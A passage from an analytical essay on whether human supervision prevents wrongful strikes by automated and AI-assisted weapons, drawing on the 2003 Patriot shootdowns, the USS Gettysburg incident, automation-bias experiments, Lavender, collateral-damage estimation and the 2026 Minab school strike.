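Let $q_i$ be the probability that condition $i$ holds, given that the earlier ones do. The operator then prevents a share $q_1 q_2 q_3 q_4 q_5$ of wrongful shots, which is only 59 percent if every $q_i$ is 0.9. The team that worried about the rescue helicopter assumed that an alarm and a rule about radioing the gun crew would prevent three-quarters of the remaining shootings. For an operator to match that, every $q_i$ would have to be about 0.94.

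The third condition is easy to overlook. An operator who sees only the gun's own display, with the launch already labelled as a drone, has almost nothing to check the label against and will usually repeat the gun's mistake. If $q_3$ drops to 0.2 and the others stay at 0.9, the operator prevents 13 percent of wrongful shots.

### How much time is left for judgement

A missile that flies at 300 metres a second and appears on radar 12 kilometres from a ship will arrive in 40 seconds. The crew cannot spend all of that time thinking. Suppose that their interceptor averages 600 metres a second and has to hit the missile at least 3 kilometres away. The radar takes 6 seconds to confirm the track, the operator's display takes 2 seconds to show it, and the launcher takes 2 seconds to respond to an order. (These figures are invented.) The missile reaches the 3-kilometre line after 30 seconds, and the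 interceptor needs 5 seconds to get there, so the time left for judgement is

$$\frac{12-3}{0.3} - \frac{3}{0.6} - 6 - 2 - 2 = 15 \text{ seconds}.$$

In 15 seconds an operator can read the label and perhaps ask one question over the radio. If the missile were twice as fast, there would be no time for either.

The operator also has less time to decide if the crew want a second shot in case the first misses. The second interceptor has to leave by the 25th second. The crew need 2 seconds to see that the first has missed, and the launcher needs another 2, so the first interception has to happen by the 21st second, when the missile is 5.7 kilometres away. The first interceptor takes 9.5 seconds to fly that far, after the launcher's 2 seconds, so the operator has to order its launch within 9.5 seconds of detection, which is 1.5 seconds after the track appears on the display.

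If the operator does nothing, a weapon that needs approval will not fire, and the missile may hit the ship. In automatic mode, the operator's silence counts as consent and the weapon will fire.

*Human-Machine Weapons Engagement Decisions* (Johnson, Miller and colleagues, 2021), a study for the US Navy, recommends adjusting the level of automation to the time available, so that the machine does more when people have less time to weigh their options. That is reasonable for defending a ship, but it removes the human check from the most hurried engagements. For those, the decision that matters is the captain's earlier one to switch on the automatic mode, with whatever aircraft are nearby at the time.

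Extra time does not guarantee a good decision either. The *Vincennes* crew had about four minutes between the Iranian airliner's appearance on radar and the decision to fire. *Machine Failing* (Ding, 2024) notes that the ship's Aegis combat system correctly showed the airliner climbing, while the crew reported that it was descending like an attacker. The display had no indicator for the rate of change in altitude, so operators had to calculate it themselves during combat by comparing readings taken at different times. Matt Jaffe, an engineer at the company that developed Aegis, had asked for such an indicator in the 1970s, but his managers had some fair objections, including limited space on the screen.

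### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

The US Army's Patriot missile system shoots down aircraft and ballistic missiles. In semi-automatic mode, an operator must authorise each launch. In automatic mode, the system fires unless an operator stops it. John Hawley, an Army engineering psychologist who worked with Patriot for more than 35 years, traces the automatic mode to Safeguard, a system built to stop nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Almost anything Safeguard detected there would have been a warhead, whereas Patriot covers lower airspace, which is full of friendly aircraft. Hawley recalls in *Patriot Wars* (2017) that in 1992 he warned the Army, without success, about relying on the automatic mode.

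During the first 30 days of the 2003 Iraq war, Patriot batteries faced nine ballistic missile attacks that they might have been expected to counter, while coalition aircraft flew 41,000 sorties, according to Defense Science Board figures cited in Brookings' *Understanding the errors introduced by military AI applications*. A system that mistook only one in 10,000 of those sorties for a missile would have produced about four false targets alongside the nine real ones.

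Late on 22 March 2003 (GMT), a Royal Air Force Tornado was descending towards its base in Kuwait. A Patriot crew saw the symbol for an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radars, heading straight at them on their screen. Their equipment sent an identification friend or foe (IFF) query, a radio signal that friendly aircraft answer automatically, and got no reply. The crew fired, killing both airmen aboard the Tornado.

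The British board of inquiry's report, *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (Ministry of Defence, 2004), lists many contributing causes. Patriot's computer recognised anti-radiation missiles by criteria that covered the many types sold around the world. The board thought the criteria should have been much narrower and based on what Iraq was known to have. The descending Tornado fitted this faulty target profile. Its IFF had also failed, probably because of a power fault that the cockpit did not display. Coalition aircraft used unencrypted IFF codes as a backup, but nobody had loaded them into the battery's equipment.

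The crew had about a minute to decide, much longer than in the missile example above. But the Army had trained them to react quickly, fire early and trust the system. Their practice had covered generic threats rather than Iraqi ones, and had not focused on spotting false alarms. If they had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed. They also lacked an independent source of information, because their communications equipment was still on its way from the United States and they could reach headquarters only by radio through another battery. The board thought that with a fuller picture of the airspace, the crew would have been more likely to recognise a friendly aircraft whose IFF was broken.

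US Central Command's investigation stressed the transponder failure. It concluded that the crew had fired in "perceived self-defense" and within the rules of engagement, found no negligence and led to no disciplinary action (American Forces Press Service, *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'*, 2004). The British board agreed that the crew had followed the rules, but counted those rules among the causes.

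After the Tornado was shot down, commanders wanted another check before any launch, so they had batteries keep their launchers on standby while the rest of the system stayed in automatic mode. The launcher switch in effect became an interlock. In early April a battery reported a ballistic missile that did not exist. Hawley attributes the false track to electromagnetic interference, and Ding explains that Patriot radars working close together could create such "ghost tracks". The tactical director at battalion headquarters ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready." According to Hawley, the director meant only to prepare, and either didn't know or forgot that the batteries were in automatic mode. The first available launcher fired. The interceptor used its own seeker to search for the ballistic missile, found a US Navy F/A-18 instead, and killed the pilot.

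A person had to act before that missile could launch, so there was nominally a human in the loop, but that person did not know what the action would do. An Army board recommended reprimanding the tactical director for not aborting the interceptor in flight, because it judged that there had been enough evidence to do so. Hawley considers this hindsight and doubts that the launch crew knew they had hit an F/A-18.

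The Air Force then barred Patriot units from firing without its specific permission, even in self-defence. This prevented further accidents, but it also largely ended Patriot's role in the war, because ballistic missiles often arrive too fast for crews to request permission. Fortunately, Iraq fired no more ballistic missiles after the change.

Hawley counts 11 Patriot launches in the war, two of which destroyed friendly aircraft. Ding counts three friendly-fire incidents in 12 engagements, because he includes one in which a Patriot radar locked on to an American F-16 and the pilot destroyed the radar with a missile.

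Hawley and Ding agree that blaming the operators misses most of the problem. Hawley stresses training and the belief, common in the Army after the 1991 Gulf War, that the system was always right. He argues that an automated system with a poorly trained crew is "a de facto fully automated system". Ding traces the problem to the development process, which gave soldiers little say until it was too late to change the design. Testers had already found that Patriot could mistake aircraft for anti-radiation missiles, but nobody corrected the fault or added it to operator training. Hawley has reason to favour an explanation that confirms his own warning, but the British findings on training support him.

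Better training has limited effect because watching a reliable machine is dull. The general who asked Hawley's laboratory for help described the job as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". Skills also fade when the machine does the work. Berzins (2021), in *Weapon Systems Safety When Deploying AI Technology*, found that many accidents with automatic controls happened when the system met something it couldn't handle and gave control back to a person who was not ready. Berzins suggests that supervisors rehearse emergencies during routine operation and that systems warn them as soon as conditions look unusual. Such warnings depend on software recognising situations it can't handle, which learned classifiers often fail to do.

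### The USS Gettysburg

In the early hours of 22 December 2024, the American cruiser *Gettysburg* fired a missile at each of two US Navy F/A-18s returning to their carrier in the Red Sea. The first crew ejected just before the missile hit, and survived. The second crew lit their afterburners, and the second missile passed one or two aircraft lengths behind their jet. Houthi forces in Yemen had been launching drones and cruise missiles at the ships that night, and the cruiser's crew had identified the first jet as a cruise missile.

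The Navy published its investigation a year later. Much of it resembles the Tornado inquiry, although the captain decided to fire and the published accounts do not list an automatic firing mode as a cause. The ship's IFF had failed repeatedly, yet the sailors on watch did not know it was out of action, according to TWZ's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet*. The data link that shares aircraft positions was down for about three hours that evening. A helicopter landing on the cruiser had forced the crew to reduce radar coverage until shortly before the shots, and the radar plane overhead had problems too. The crew thought all friendly aircraft had landed.

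A human supervisor who relies on a faulty identification friend or foe (IFF) system is no better informed than a computer that relies on it. Breaking Defense (2025) reports that investigators faulted a crew for trusting their ship's technology too much, but blamed the captain most because the available information as a whole did not justify firing.

Some of the people who might have corrected the captain were in a poor position to do so. The *Gettysburg* had spent only seven of the previous 45 days with the carrier group whose air defence it was coordinating. U.S. Fleet Forces Command's *Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations* (2025) lists a "lack of forceful backup on the cruiser" among the causes, which in Navy usage means that sailors did not object firmly enough to a bad decision. The engagement was also hard to stop. Air Force Times' *Five minutes of chaos*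 (2025) quotes a radio call of "Stop shooting at us" and the finding that the battle watch captain gave no order to cease fire for almost five minutes. According to TWZ, the ship's crew ignored or did not hear calls to stop.

The Navy has since spent more than $55 million correcting faults in Aegis, including an IFF problem that also affected other ships, and has begun 15 training initiatives. That is a better response than punishing the captain alone. But the accident casts doubt on the idea that keeping a person in charge of each shot will prevent such mistakes.

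### Experiments on automation bias

People show automation bias when they rely on a machine more than its reliability justifies. They may miss a problem because the machine raised no alarm, or act on its bad advice. The opposite error, algorithm aversion, is rejecting a machine's advice when it is better than one's own judgement.

*Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) tested both in about 9,000 adults from nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Participants looked at pictures of aircraft and decided whether each belonged to their own military or an enemy's. After five practice rounds with feedback, they did ten more in which the aircraft's features were partly or fully hidden and they had 10 or 7 seconds to answer. In most of these rounds, they then received a recommendation from a supposed AI or human analyst, described either as extensively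 tested or as still in testing, and could change their answer. The advice was right or wrong at random.

People with the least knowledge and experience of AI had a 20 percent chance of switching their answer after advice from an AI. The chance was 25 percent for people with a moderate amount and 16 percent for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn read this as a version of the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which a little knowledge makes people overconfident. People were also about 3.5 percentage points more likely to switch after AI advice in harder rounds.

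These percentages count switches to correct advice as well as switches to wrong advice, so they are not error rates. Participants also did little better than guessing in practice, averaging 2.65 correct rounds out of 5 when guessing would give 2.5. It is sensible for someone who can barely tell the aircraft apart to listen to an adviser described as well tested. The study is good evidence that background affects how people treat advice, but it doesn't predict how often a trained operator would approve a wrongful shot.

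*What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) repeats the experiment with 236 US Army cadets at West Point and compares them with 702 civilians of similar age from the earlier sample who had attended university. The paper's tables show the cadets switching in 14 percent of rounds and the civilians in 23 percent, while its text gives 6.5 and 11.6 percent. Either way, the cadets switched roughly 40 percent less often. They also paid more attention to how well tested the adviser was than to whether it was an AI. In the easier rounds, where people could check the answer, the civilians followed wrong AI advice in 9 percent of trials.

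Military education may help, as Kahn and colleagues suggest, but the cadets were also better at the task. They got 77 percent of the practice rounds right against the civilians' 52 percent, and people who are good at a task have less reason to change their answers. The cadets also took part in 2025, three years after the civilians, when ordinary people had far more experience of AI. A cadet earning bonus points in a course is under much less pressure than a crew that thinks a missile is coming.

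The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people reviewed an AI's suggested labels. They corrected fewer of its errors when a correction took extra work, and also when they already liked AI. A targeting display that lets an officer approve with one click but requires a written reason for rejection would push people towards approval, even if the law and the training manual favoured rejection.

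Repetition weakens the check further. Military Times' *The military's fabled human in the loop for AI is dangerously misleading* (2026), an opinion article, describes a medical radiation machine that stopped so often with meaningless error messages that its operators habitually pressed "P" to proceed. By restarting it several times, one operator unknowingly gave a patient repeated overdoses. False alarms caused that habit, but a very accurate machine can cause it too. An officer who reviews 20 targets a shift from a system that errs once in 1,000 would see an average of one error every 50 shifts. Kahn and colleagues cite earlier research in which people made more automation-bias errors with consistently accurate systems than with ones whose accuracy varied. Improving the classifier may therefore make its supervisor worse at catching its errors, and a team that measures the two separately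 will miss this effect.

### The dispute over Lavender

The best-known allegation of rushed human review concerns Lavender, software that the Israeli army used in Gaza. In April 2024 the magazine +972 and its Hebrew partner Local Call published interviews with six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers. They said the software had marked as many as 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants, and that the army knew the software was wrong in about 10 percent of cases. One officer said he spent about 20 seconds on each target, mainly to check that the person was a man.

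The Israeli military denied this. It said it did not use an AI system to identify militants or predict whether someone was one, and described Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence. It also said that analysts had to examine each target independently and check that an attack would comply with international law.

Kahn and colleagues, citing later reporting by the *Washington Post*, think the accounts of reviews lasting seconds were "likely incorrect", and that the use of Lavender reflected how much uncertainty commanders had chosen to accept. They say this only in a footnote. Both explanations could also be true, because commanders who accept a high error rate have little reason to demand long reviews. Time-stamped records of who reviewed each name, and for how long, could settle much of the dispute, but the military has not published any.

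If the officers' account is accurate, the review was too short and also checked the wrong thing. Confirming that a target is male does not show whether he is a civilian, so even a careful reviewer would have caught few of the errors that mattered.

Lavender recommended people for attack but did not fire anything, so it was not itself an autonomous weapon. Such software still changes human supervision, because fewer people handle more targets. Research cited by Kahn and colleagues found that about 20 staff in one Army corps, using the American system Maven, matched the performance of a targeting cell that had needed more than 2,000 during the Iraq war. Some of the 2,000 presumably did checks that the software now does, or that nobody does. In September 2026, months after a deadly strike on a school in Minab, Iran, witnesses told Congress that human approval might not be enough to ensure control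 over AI-enabled decisions (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*).

### Preventing harm or taking the blame

Many governments and campaigners treat human control as the main safeguard on these weapons, and there is a decent case for it. A person can use information that no designer anticipated. After the Patriot accidents, the Defense Science Board called for more operator involvement, and the Army began teaching crews to question the system's labels. Accident records also make supervisors look worse than they are. When a crew correctly refuses to fire at a false track, there is no wreckage and usually no inquiry, so nobody knows how many such cases there have been.

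Critics reply that the operator's real function is often to be held responsible when something goes wrong. The researcher Madeleine Clare Elish calls this a "moral crumple zone", because the operator absorbs the blame as the front of a car absorbs the force of a crash. Hawley writes that officials think little more than "a warm body at the system's control station" is enough to meet the Pentagon's requirement for "positive human control". Ding found that the official report on the *Vincennes* referred to the captain more than 70 times but never mentioned the company that developed Aegis.

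The critics are right about many existing arrangements, but their argument does not show that supervision can't work. CSET's *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, which compares the Army's use of Patriot with the Navy's use of Aegis, concludes that doctrine and training can build in automation bias or reduce it, but that mishaps remain possible either way. In December 2024 the *Gettysburg*, an Aegis ship, shot down a US Navy fighter by mistake.

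A program can measure how well its supervisors perform. Testers could insert false targets without warning into long, uneventful watches and count how often the operators stop the shot. The helicopter team assumed that people would prevent three-quarters of wrongful shots, a rate low enough to check with a small test. If 11 different crews each faced one false target and all of them stopped the shot, the result would support that assumption at 95 percent confidence.

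Tests of human supervisors must include surprise. In tests of Aegis before the *Vincennes* disaster, crews could work out roughly when a threat would appear and from which direction, so the results were weak evidence of how a tired crew would perform on an ordinary night. Hawley reported in 2017 that when Patriot tests did not follow the script, crews still made the kinds of mistakes that had killed three airmen in 2003.

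## When harm reaches people other than the intended target

The harbour gun that killed the ferry passengers had correctly identified its target, a drone boat, so a supervisor watching the screen would have had no reason to stop it. Weapons kill civilians, and sometimes friendly forces such as the airmen whom Patriot crews shot down, in several different ways. A control that prevents one kind of accident may not prevent the others.

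### How the wrong people get hit

| What goes wrong | Control meant to catch it | What the control depends on |
|---|---|---|
| A crew or its software picks the wrong object | Identification rules and a no-strike list | Somebody comparing the object with the list before firing |
| The record behind the target is out of date | Regular review of records and fresh images before a strike | Corrections reaching the database that planners use |
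| The weapon misses | Guidance, reliability tests and a margin around the target | Few faulty weapons and correct coordinates |
| The effects spread too far | An estimate of incidental harm and a choice of warhead, fuze and angle | Knowing what is in and around the target |
| People arrive after the decision | A last look before release and an abort command | A view of the target and enough time to act |

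In October 2015 the crew of an American gunship attacked a Médecins Sans Frontières hospital in Kunduz, Afghanistan, and killed 42 people. The crew were looking for a building that the Taliban had seized. Their coordinates led to an open field, so they chose a large building nearby that roughly matched its description. The hospital was on the military's no-strike list, but the crew did not have the list on board, and headquarters did not check the coordinates against it in time.

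Guided weapons miss far less often than unguided ones. Engineers measure accuracy by the circular error probable (CEP), the distance from the aim point within which half the weapons land. If the misses follow the usual bell-shaped pattern, the share that land more than a distance $r$ away is

$$2^{-(r/\text{CEP})^2}.$$

With a CEP of 5 metres, about one weapon in 500 lands more than 15 metres from the aim point, but the formula only describes weapons that work. In February 1991, a British laser-guided bomb meant for a bridge in Fallujah, Iraq, went off course and hit a market, killing dozens of people. If one weapon in 100 has a fault like that, faults will cause about five times as many large misses as ordinary scatter.

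A weapon can also hit its target and do more damage than its users expected. In March 2017 an American bomb struck a building in Mosul, Iraq, where two snipers were firing from the roof. Planners had chosen the bomb to confine the damage to the upper floor, but the building collapsed and killed more than 100 people sheltering inside. US investigators concluded that the bomb had set off explosives that Islamic State had put in the building, but some residents disputed this.

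An abort command would not always protect people who enter the target area after a weapon has been released. During NATO's 1999 air campaign against Yugoslavia, a passenger train came onto a bridge at Grdelica just before a guided bomb struck, and at least ten people died. The weapons officer was steering the bomb by video but saw the train too late to turn the bomb away.

### How American planners estimate incidental harm

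Before a planned strike, American planners estimate the danger to civilians with a procedure called the collateral damage methodology. The Joint Chiefs of Staff set it out in an instruction, of which a 2012 version is public. The planners begin with crude, cautious assumptions and do more detailed work only if those assumptions reveal a danger:

| Level | What the planners work out |
|---|---|
| 1 | Whether the target is a valid military one, and whether anything civilian or protected is near enough for common weapons to harm it |
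| 2 | Whether a general class of weapon, such as guided bombs, would keep its effects away from those objects |
| 3 | Whether a particular warhead and fuze would |
| 4 | Whether a refined plan would, given how nearby buildings are constructed and details such as the direction of attack |
| 5 | How many civilians the strike would be likely to kill or injure |

At the lower levels, planners draw a hazard area around the aim point that allows for the weapon's likely error, blast and fragments. If nothing civilian lies inside, they rate the risk as low, and the commander can approve the strike under the restrictions assumed at that level. A 2009 Joint Staff briefing described the standard for low risk as a less than 10 percent chance that a civilian suffers a serious or fatal wound.

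At level 5 the planners need to know how many people are in each building, and they usually take this from tables of typical numbers for each kind of building by day and by night. In simplified form, the estimate is

$$E = \sum_i A_i\, d_i\, k_i,$$

where $A_i$ is the floor area of building $i$, $d_i$ the number of people per square metre, and $k_i$ the share of them that the weapon would kill or injure.

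In this invented example, the target is a warehouse full of drone parts, with a workshop and a block of flats inside the hazard area. By day the workshop holds 12 people and the flats hold 9. The bomb would kill or injure half the people in the workshop and a fifth of those in the flats, so the estimate is 7.8 casualties. At night the workshop is empty but the flats hold 27 people, so the estimate is 5.4. Using a smaller warhead at night, with effects that don't reach the flats, reduces the estimate to zero.

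The estimate helps determine who may approve the strike. In the 2003 invasion of Iraq, commanders needed Defense Secretary Donald Rumsfeld's approval for any strike they expected to kill more than 30 civilians. They proposed more than 50 such strikes, and Rumsfeld approved all of them, according to Michael Gordon's reporting that year. A threshold like this makes a senior person answer for the decision, but it doesn't limit the harm. The Joint Staff later dropped the fixed cutoff from its doctrine.

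Some evidence suggests that the procedure, or at least the time it takes, saves lives. A 2008 Human Rights Watch study of air strikes in Afghanistan found that planned strikes rarely killed civilians. Most civilian deaths came from hurried strikes supporting ground troops in combat, which left much less time for an estimate. The hurried strikes also happened in harder conditions, so the whole difference cannot be credited to planning.

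The instruction states several limits of the method. The method does not count secondary explosions, such as the one US investigators blamed in Mosul, because planners cannot predict them consistently. It also leaves out weapon malfunctions and people who happen to be passing. The tables of typical occupancy can also be badly wrong in a war, when three displaced families may be sharing one flat.

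The method needs an aim point, but an autonomous weapon that picks its own target does not have one when the commander switches it on. Planners could calculate $E$ for every point where the weapon is allowed to attack and approve the mission only if the worst result is acceptable. This is practical for two square kilometres of harbour. In a city, however, the worst point would usually be next to a full apartment building, so planners would have to either forbid the mission or let the weapon estimate $E$ itself.

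The largest gap is in the first level. The estimate covers civilians near the target and generally treats people inside a military building as combatants, so if the planners' record lists a school as a barracks, the method can return a falsely reassuring estimate of zero.

### Accurate strikes on outdated records

On 7 May 1999 an American bomber hit the Chinese embassy in Belgrade with five satellite-guided bombs and killed three people. The bombs landed where the planners had aimed them, but the CIA had meant to attack a Yugoslav arms agency a few hundred metres away. It had worked out the agency's position by a crude method based on street numbers. Officials then checked the site against their databases, which still placed the embassy at the address it had left in 1996, so several checks failed for the same reason.

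Suppose that 2 percent of the records in a target database are out of date, so that the building is no longer military. If a force attacks 1,000 of those targets and catches none of the errors, it will hit about

$$1{,}000 \times 0.02 = 20$$

wrong sites. A more accurate missile does not change that number, and may even make matters worse for the people in the building.

Records of how sites are used go out of date unless analysts review them. If a share $\lambda$ of sites changes use each year and analysts review every record once every $T$ years, about $\lambda T/2$ of the records are wrong on average. With 1 percent of sites changing each year and a review every four years, 2 percent are wrong. Reviewing every record each year would cut that share to 0.5 percent but take four times as much work.

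Checks just before a strike can catch many of the remaining errors if the checkers keep up. Suppose that one target record in 50 is out of date on average, and that a team of analysts can check 50 records a day and catches 90 percent of the outdated ones. If the force attacks 50 targets a day, it hits a wrong site about once in ten days. If software lets planners prepare 500 targets a day and the force attacks them all, a team of the same size leaves 450 records unchecked. The force then hits about nine wrong sites a day, roughly 90 times as many as before, with only ten times as many strikes.

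### The school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the American and Israeli air campaign against Iran, a US Tomahawk cruise missile struck the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in Minab, in the south of the country. *U.N. Fact-Finders Accuse America of War Crimes in Iran* (Shalev, 2026) reports that the local prosecutor counted 156 dead, including 120 schoolchildren and 26 teachers, and that an independent count found 157. Iranian state media put the toll at 168.

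*Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon's AI targeting push* (Livingstone, 2026) reports that the building was less than 100 yards from a naval base of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps (IRGC). It had stood inside the base's perimeter until a wall was built between them sometime from 2013 to 2016. Satellite images show that the site had separate entrances by early 2016, and an outdoor play area is visible on Google Earth from 2017 (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026). Anyone who checked a recent image for signs that the building was separate from the base had a good chance of finding them.

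The Pentagon investigated the Minab school strike but had not published its findings by late September. The main public account of them is a Bloomberg report from that month, based on officials familiar with the inquiry and summarised in *How an AI-assisted 'Kill Chain' led to the Minab school strike* (Chennamkulath, 2026). The officials described a chain of failures: old intelligence, a wrong classification of the site, compressed timelines and heavy reliance on AI-enabled systems. US databases still listed the location as an IRGC facility. Some analysts had noticed changes at the site, but nobody had entered them in the main database planners used for targeting.

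Other reports, also based on unnamed sources, add details to this account. The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* cites a source who said that a separate surveillance tool had detected the changes, but that this information never reached the database either. According to a CNN report carried by Egypt Independent, senior commanders bypassed warnings in the databases that intelligence on potential Iranian targets was badly out of date. Two of CNN's sources said the commanders did this for "expediency", in a rush to supply targets at the start of the war.

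If that is right, the military had a warning, which a commander in a hurry can dismiss, when it needed an interlock. The targeting software could have blocked any record older than a set limit until an analyst had looked at a new image. The Department of Defense already recommends a similar time limit on a person's approval of a drone's target.

### Was AI to blame?

The Minab strike used a Tomahawk, which flies to a target that people have given it, and commanders had approved the strike, so this was not an accident with an autonomous weapon. The software at issue supported targeting, as Lavender did, and how much AI was to blame is disputed.

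According to Amnesty International, Admiral Brad Cooper, the US commander for the Middle East, confirmed in March that American forces were using advanced AI tools to process large amounts of data. Maven helped to identify targets for the campaign, according to Newswav's *Old intelligence and AI?*. In the weeks before the war, planners reportedly added hundreds of locations to the lists of potential targets. It is unclear whether the school was among them or had been on a list since the time it belonged to the base.

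The New York Times (2026) reported in March that investigators were examining whether AI models or other data-processing programs had caused the mistake. It added that Anthropic's Claude worked with Maven to identify points of interest but did not directly create targets. Bloomberg's later account of "heavy reliance" on AI suggests a larger role, but none of these reports shows that a program misread a picture of the school or chose it without human involvement.

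People can make this mistake with paper maps, as they did with the Belgrade embassy, and a careful planner who trusted the school's record in 2026 could have approved the same strike. The more plausible criticism of AI is about pace. If software let planners prepare far more targets for the first day than analysts could review, it made an old error more likely to get through, even if every program worked as intended. Outsiders can't test this because the Pentagon has not released how many targets the analysts reviewed, how long they spent on each, or when the school's record was last updated.

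Staff cuts may also have weakened the checking. The Pentagon's programme for reducing civilian harm, launched in 2022, called for analysts to map where civilians were in real time and study the risks before an attack. The Trump administration ended it in 2025, according to *The U.S. Built a Blueprint to Avoid Civilian War Casualties* (Allam, 2026). In a PBS broadcast carried by WHYY, a US official was reported as saying that cuts had reduced the responsible Pentagon office by 90 percent and the corresponding staff at the Middle East command by two-thirds. In the same broadcast, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth defended the military's efforts to avoid civilian casualties and accused Iran of moving rocket launchers close to schools and hospitals, though he did not connect this to the strike in Minab.

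Current and former officials told Allam that the programme would almost certainly have reduced civilian casualties over the past year. The general claim is plausible, because mapping civilians is the appropriate control for outdated records. But nobody has shown that the missing staff would have reviewed this target, and commanders who bypassed one warning might have bypassed another.

### The UN findings and the American response

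In September 2026 a fact-finding mission appointed by the UN Human Rights Council concluded that the school building was the "intended point of impact", according to AP's *UN-backed experts cite possible US war crimes in Iran strikes* (2026). The mission therefore ruled out a stray missile or damage from an attack on the base next door. It found that two munitions had hit the school a short time apart, according to YAC News' *UN investigators conclude the US committed war crimes* (2026). After the first one hit the lower floor, children went upstairs, and the second killed many of them there.

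The mission found "reasonable grounds to believe" that the United States had committed the war crime of launching an indiscriminate attack. That standard is lower than a criminal court's. The mission also had no American evidence, because the US government did not answer its requests. The report also covers Iran's crimes against its own people, so only some of the mission's 73 interviews would have concerned the strikes.

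Lawyers disagree about the mission's reasoning. Rona (2026), in *Parsing the UN Fact-Finding Mission’s Report on U.S. Strikes in Iran*, describes the finding as one of reckless failure to verify the target and thinks the mission could have argued its case better. Opinio Juris' *The Iran IIFFM’s Unconvincing War Crimes Analysis* (2026) rejects the analysis, although its author has no doubt that the United States committed war crimes during the conflict. The difficulty partly concerns intent. Planners who aim at a building they honestly but wrongly believe is a barracks have made a mistake about the facts, which is often a defence to a war crime. That defence is much weaker for someone who knew the record was old and chose not to check it.

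A state can break the law of war without any individual being guilty of a crime. Amnesty International argues that relying on outdated intelligence about the school would be a serious violation of the duty to take feasible precautions. Human Rights Watch's *Iran* also said the strike could not be dismissed as a blameless mistake. For assurance, the important part of that duty is what counts as feasible. It is hard to argue that checking a new satellite image of a fixed building was not feasible when analysts apparently had done so.

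The mission also examined a strike on the city of Lamerd on the same day, in which a missile scattered tungsten pellets over a sports complex and homes and killed 22 people. Rona reports that the mission judged the strike disproportionate because the weapon chosen spreads fragments over a wide area. US Central Command denies responsibility for the strike. If the mission is right, a correct database would not have been enough to protect the people in Lamerd, because the weapon spread fragments too widely to be used there.

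American officials have released little about either strike. In July, AP (2026) cited an unnamed US official as saying that the military had evidence almost immediately that something had struck the site of the school. Later that month, members of Congress demanded that the Pentagon release its findings on the Iran school strike (Stewart and Ali, 2026). Officials came closest to an admission on 19 May, when Cooper said the Pentagon's inquiry had "correlated" the strike with an American missile, according to Shalev.

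Central Command has since tightened its targeting procedures and expanded its use of AI to verify intelligence, according to The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL*. Using software to look for outdated records makes sense and may be one of the better uses of AI in targeting. But it would not have helped in Minab if its warnings had gone to a separate system or commanders had been free to ignore them.

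### The Airwars study of Somalia

Minab is a single case and cannot show whether military AI reduces or increases civilian harm over many strikes. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026), published on 18 November 2026 by Airwars, a group that records civilian casualties, examines this question in Somalia. According to Katrina Manson's book *Project Maven*, Maven arrived in December 2017 at an airbase there used by American special forces. Its developers had trained the models on thousands of hours of drone footage from the country. The study finds that civilian harm increased with the introduction of AI, and finds no evidence that AI reduced it.

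The argument relies on timing because the number of strikes in which Maven played a part is classified. Without that information, nobody outside the military can compare strikes that used the software with similar strikes that did not. But other things changed in Somalia at about the same time. In March 2017 President Trump loosened the rules for attacks there, and the US military's declared strikes rose from 35 in 2017 to 63 in 2019.

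An increase in strikes could hide a benefit from the software. If the number of strikes doubled while better identification cut the harm from each one by a quarter, total harm would still rise by half. But the software may also have helped the military carry out more strikes, in which case it would be partly responsible for the total harm even if each strike became safer. The study is a good reason to doubt that Maven made the war in Somalia less deadly for civilians, but it cannot show that Maven made it deadlier.

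Shabibi also describes a 2019 strike in Barisha, Syria, during the American raid on the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi. Most surveillance was directed at his compound. Maven detected a vehicle that the human observers had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack on it. Two men died, and a third, Barakat, lost an arm. He said they were farm workers driving home from an olive press. The US military rejected his claim and never released the results of a second review.

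If Barakat's account is true, Maven worked as intended, because it detected a real vehicle. But detecting a vehicle does not show who is inside, and without the software the men would probably have driven home unnoticed. Better detection can therefore increase civilian harm when a commander treats whatever the software finds as hostile.

### Could autonomy reduce the harm?

People make enough of these errors to leave a lot of room for improvement. Work's source put the share due to misidentification at about half for American forces in Afghanistan, but the share is uncertain because it depends heavily on who investigates. In 2021 the journalist Azmat Khan compared Pentagon records of air strikes in Iraq and Syria with evidence she gathered at dozens of the sites. The records listed misidentification as a factor in only 4 percent of cases. At the sites Khan visited, it was a major factor in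 17 percent of strikes, and those strikes caused nearly a third of the civilian deaths and injuries. Official reviews may miss misidentification because an official who watches the same video as the crew can repeat the crew's mistake.

In a 2022 study, *Leveraging AI to Mitigate Civilian Harm*, Larry Lewis and Andrew Ilachinski of CNA, a research organisation that works for the US military, proposed software that could warn a crew when somebody walks into the target area, when the scene no longer matches the one planners used for their estimate, or when a building carries a protective symbol such as a red cross. Each warning addresses a known cause of civilian deaths. In August 2021 an American drone strike in Kabul killed ten civilians, seven of them children, and a later review of the video found a child in view two minutes before the launch. Software designed only to detect people might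 have detected the child, because it would not have been biased by hours of expecting to see a terrorist.

Ronald Arkin has long argued that armed robots could cause less harm than soldiers. A robot doesn't fear for its life, so it can wait for a clearer view before firing, even if it is shot at first. Fear and anger do contribute to some killings of civilians. But a robot's commander still decides how much risk to accept and, as with the harbour gun, waiting can endanger the people the weapon protects. Waiting also helps only if the robot can recognise what it sees.

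The evidence that autonomous weapons would harm fewer civilians is mostly indirect. Guided weapons miss less often than unguided ones, and people make many errors that a good detector might catch. This supports automating particular functions, such as guidance and detection, more than it supports handing over the whole decision. Commanders who trust the software to avoid civilians may also attack in places they would once have left alone, which could offset any reduction in harm.

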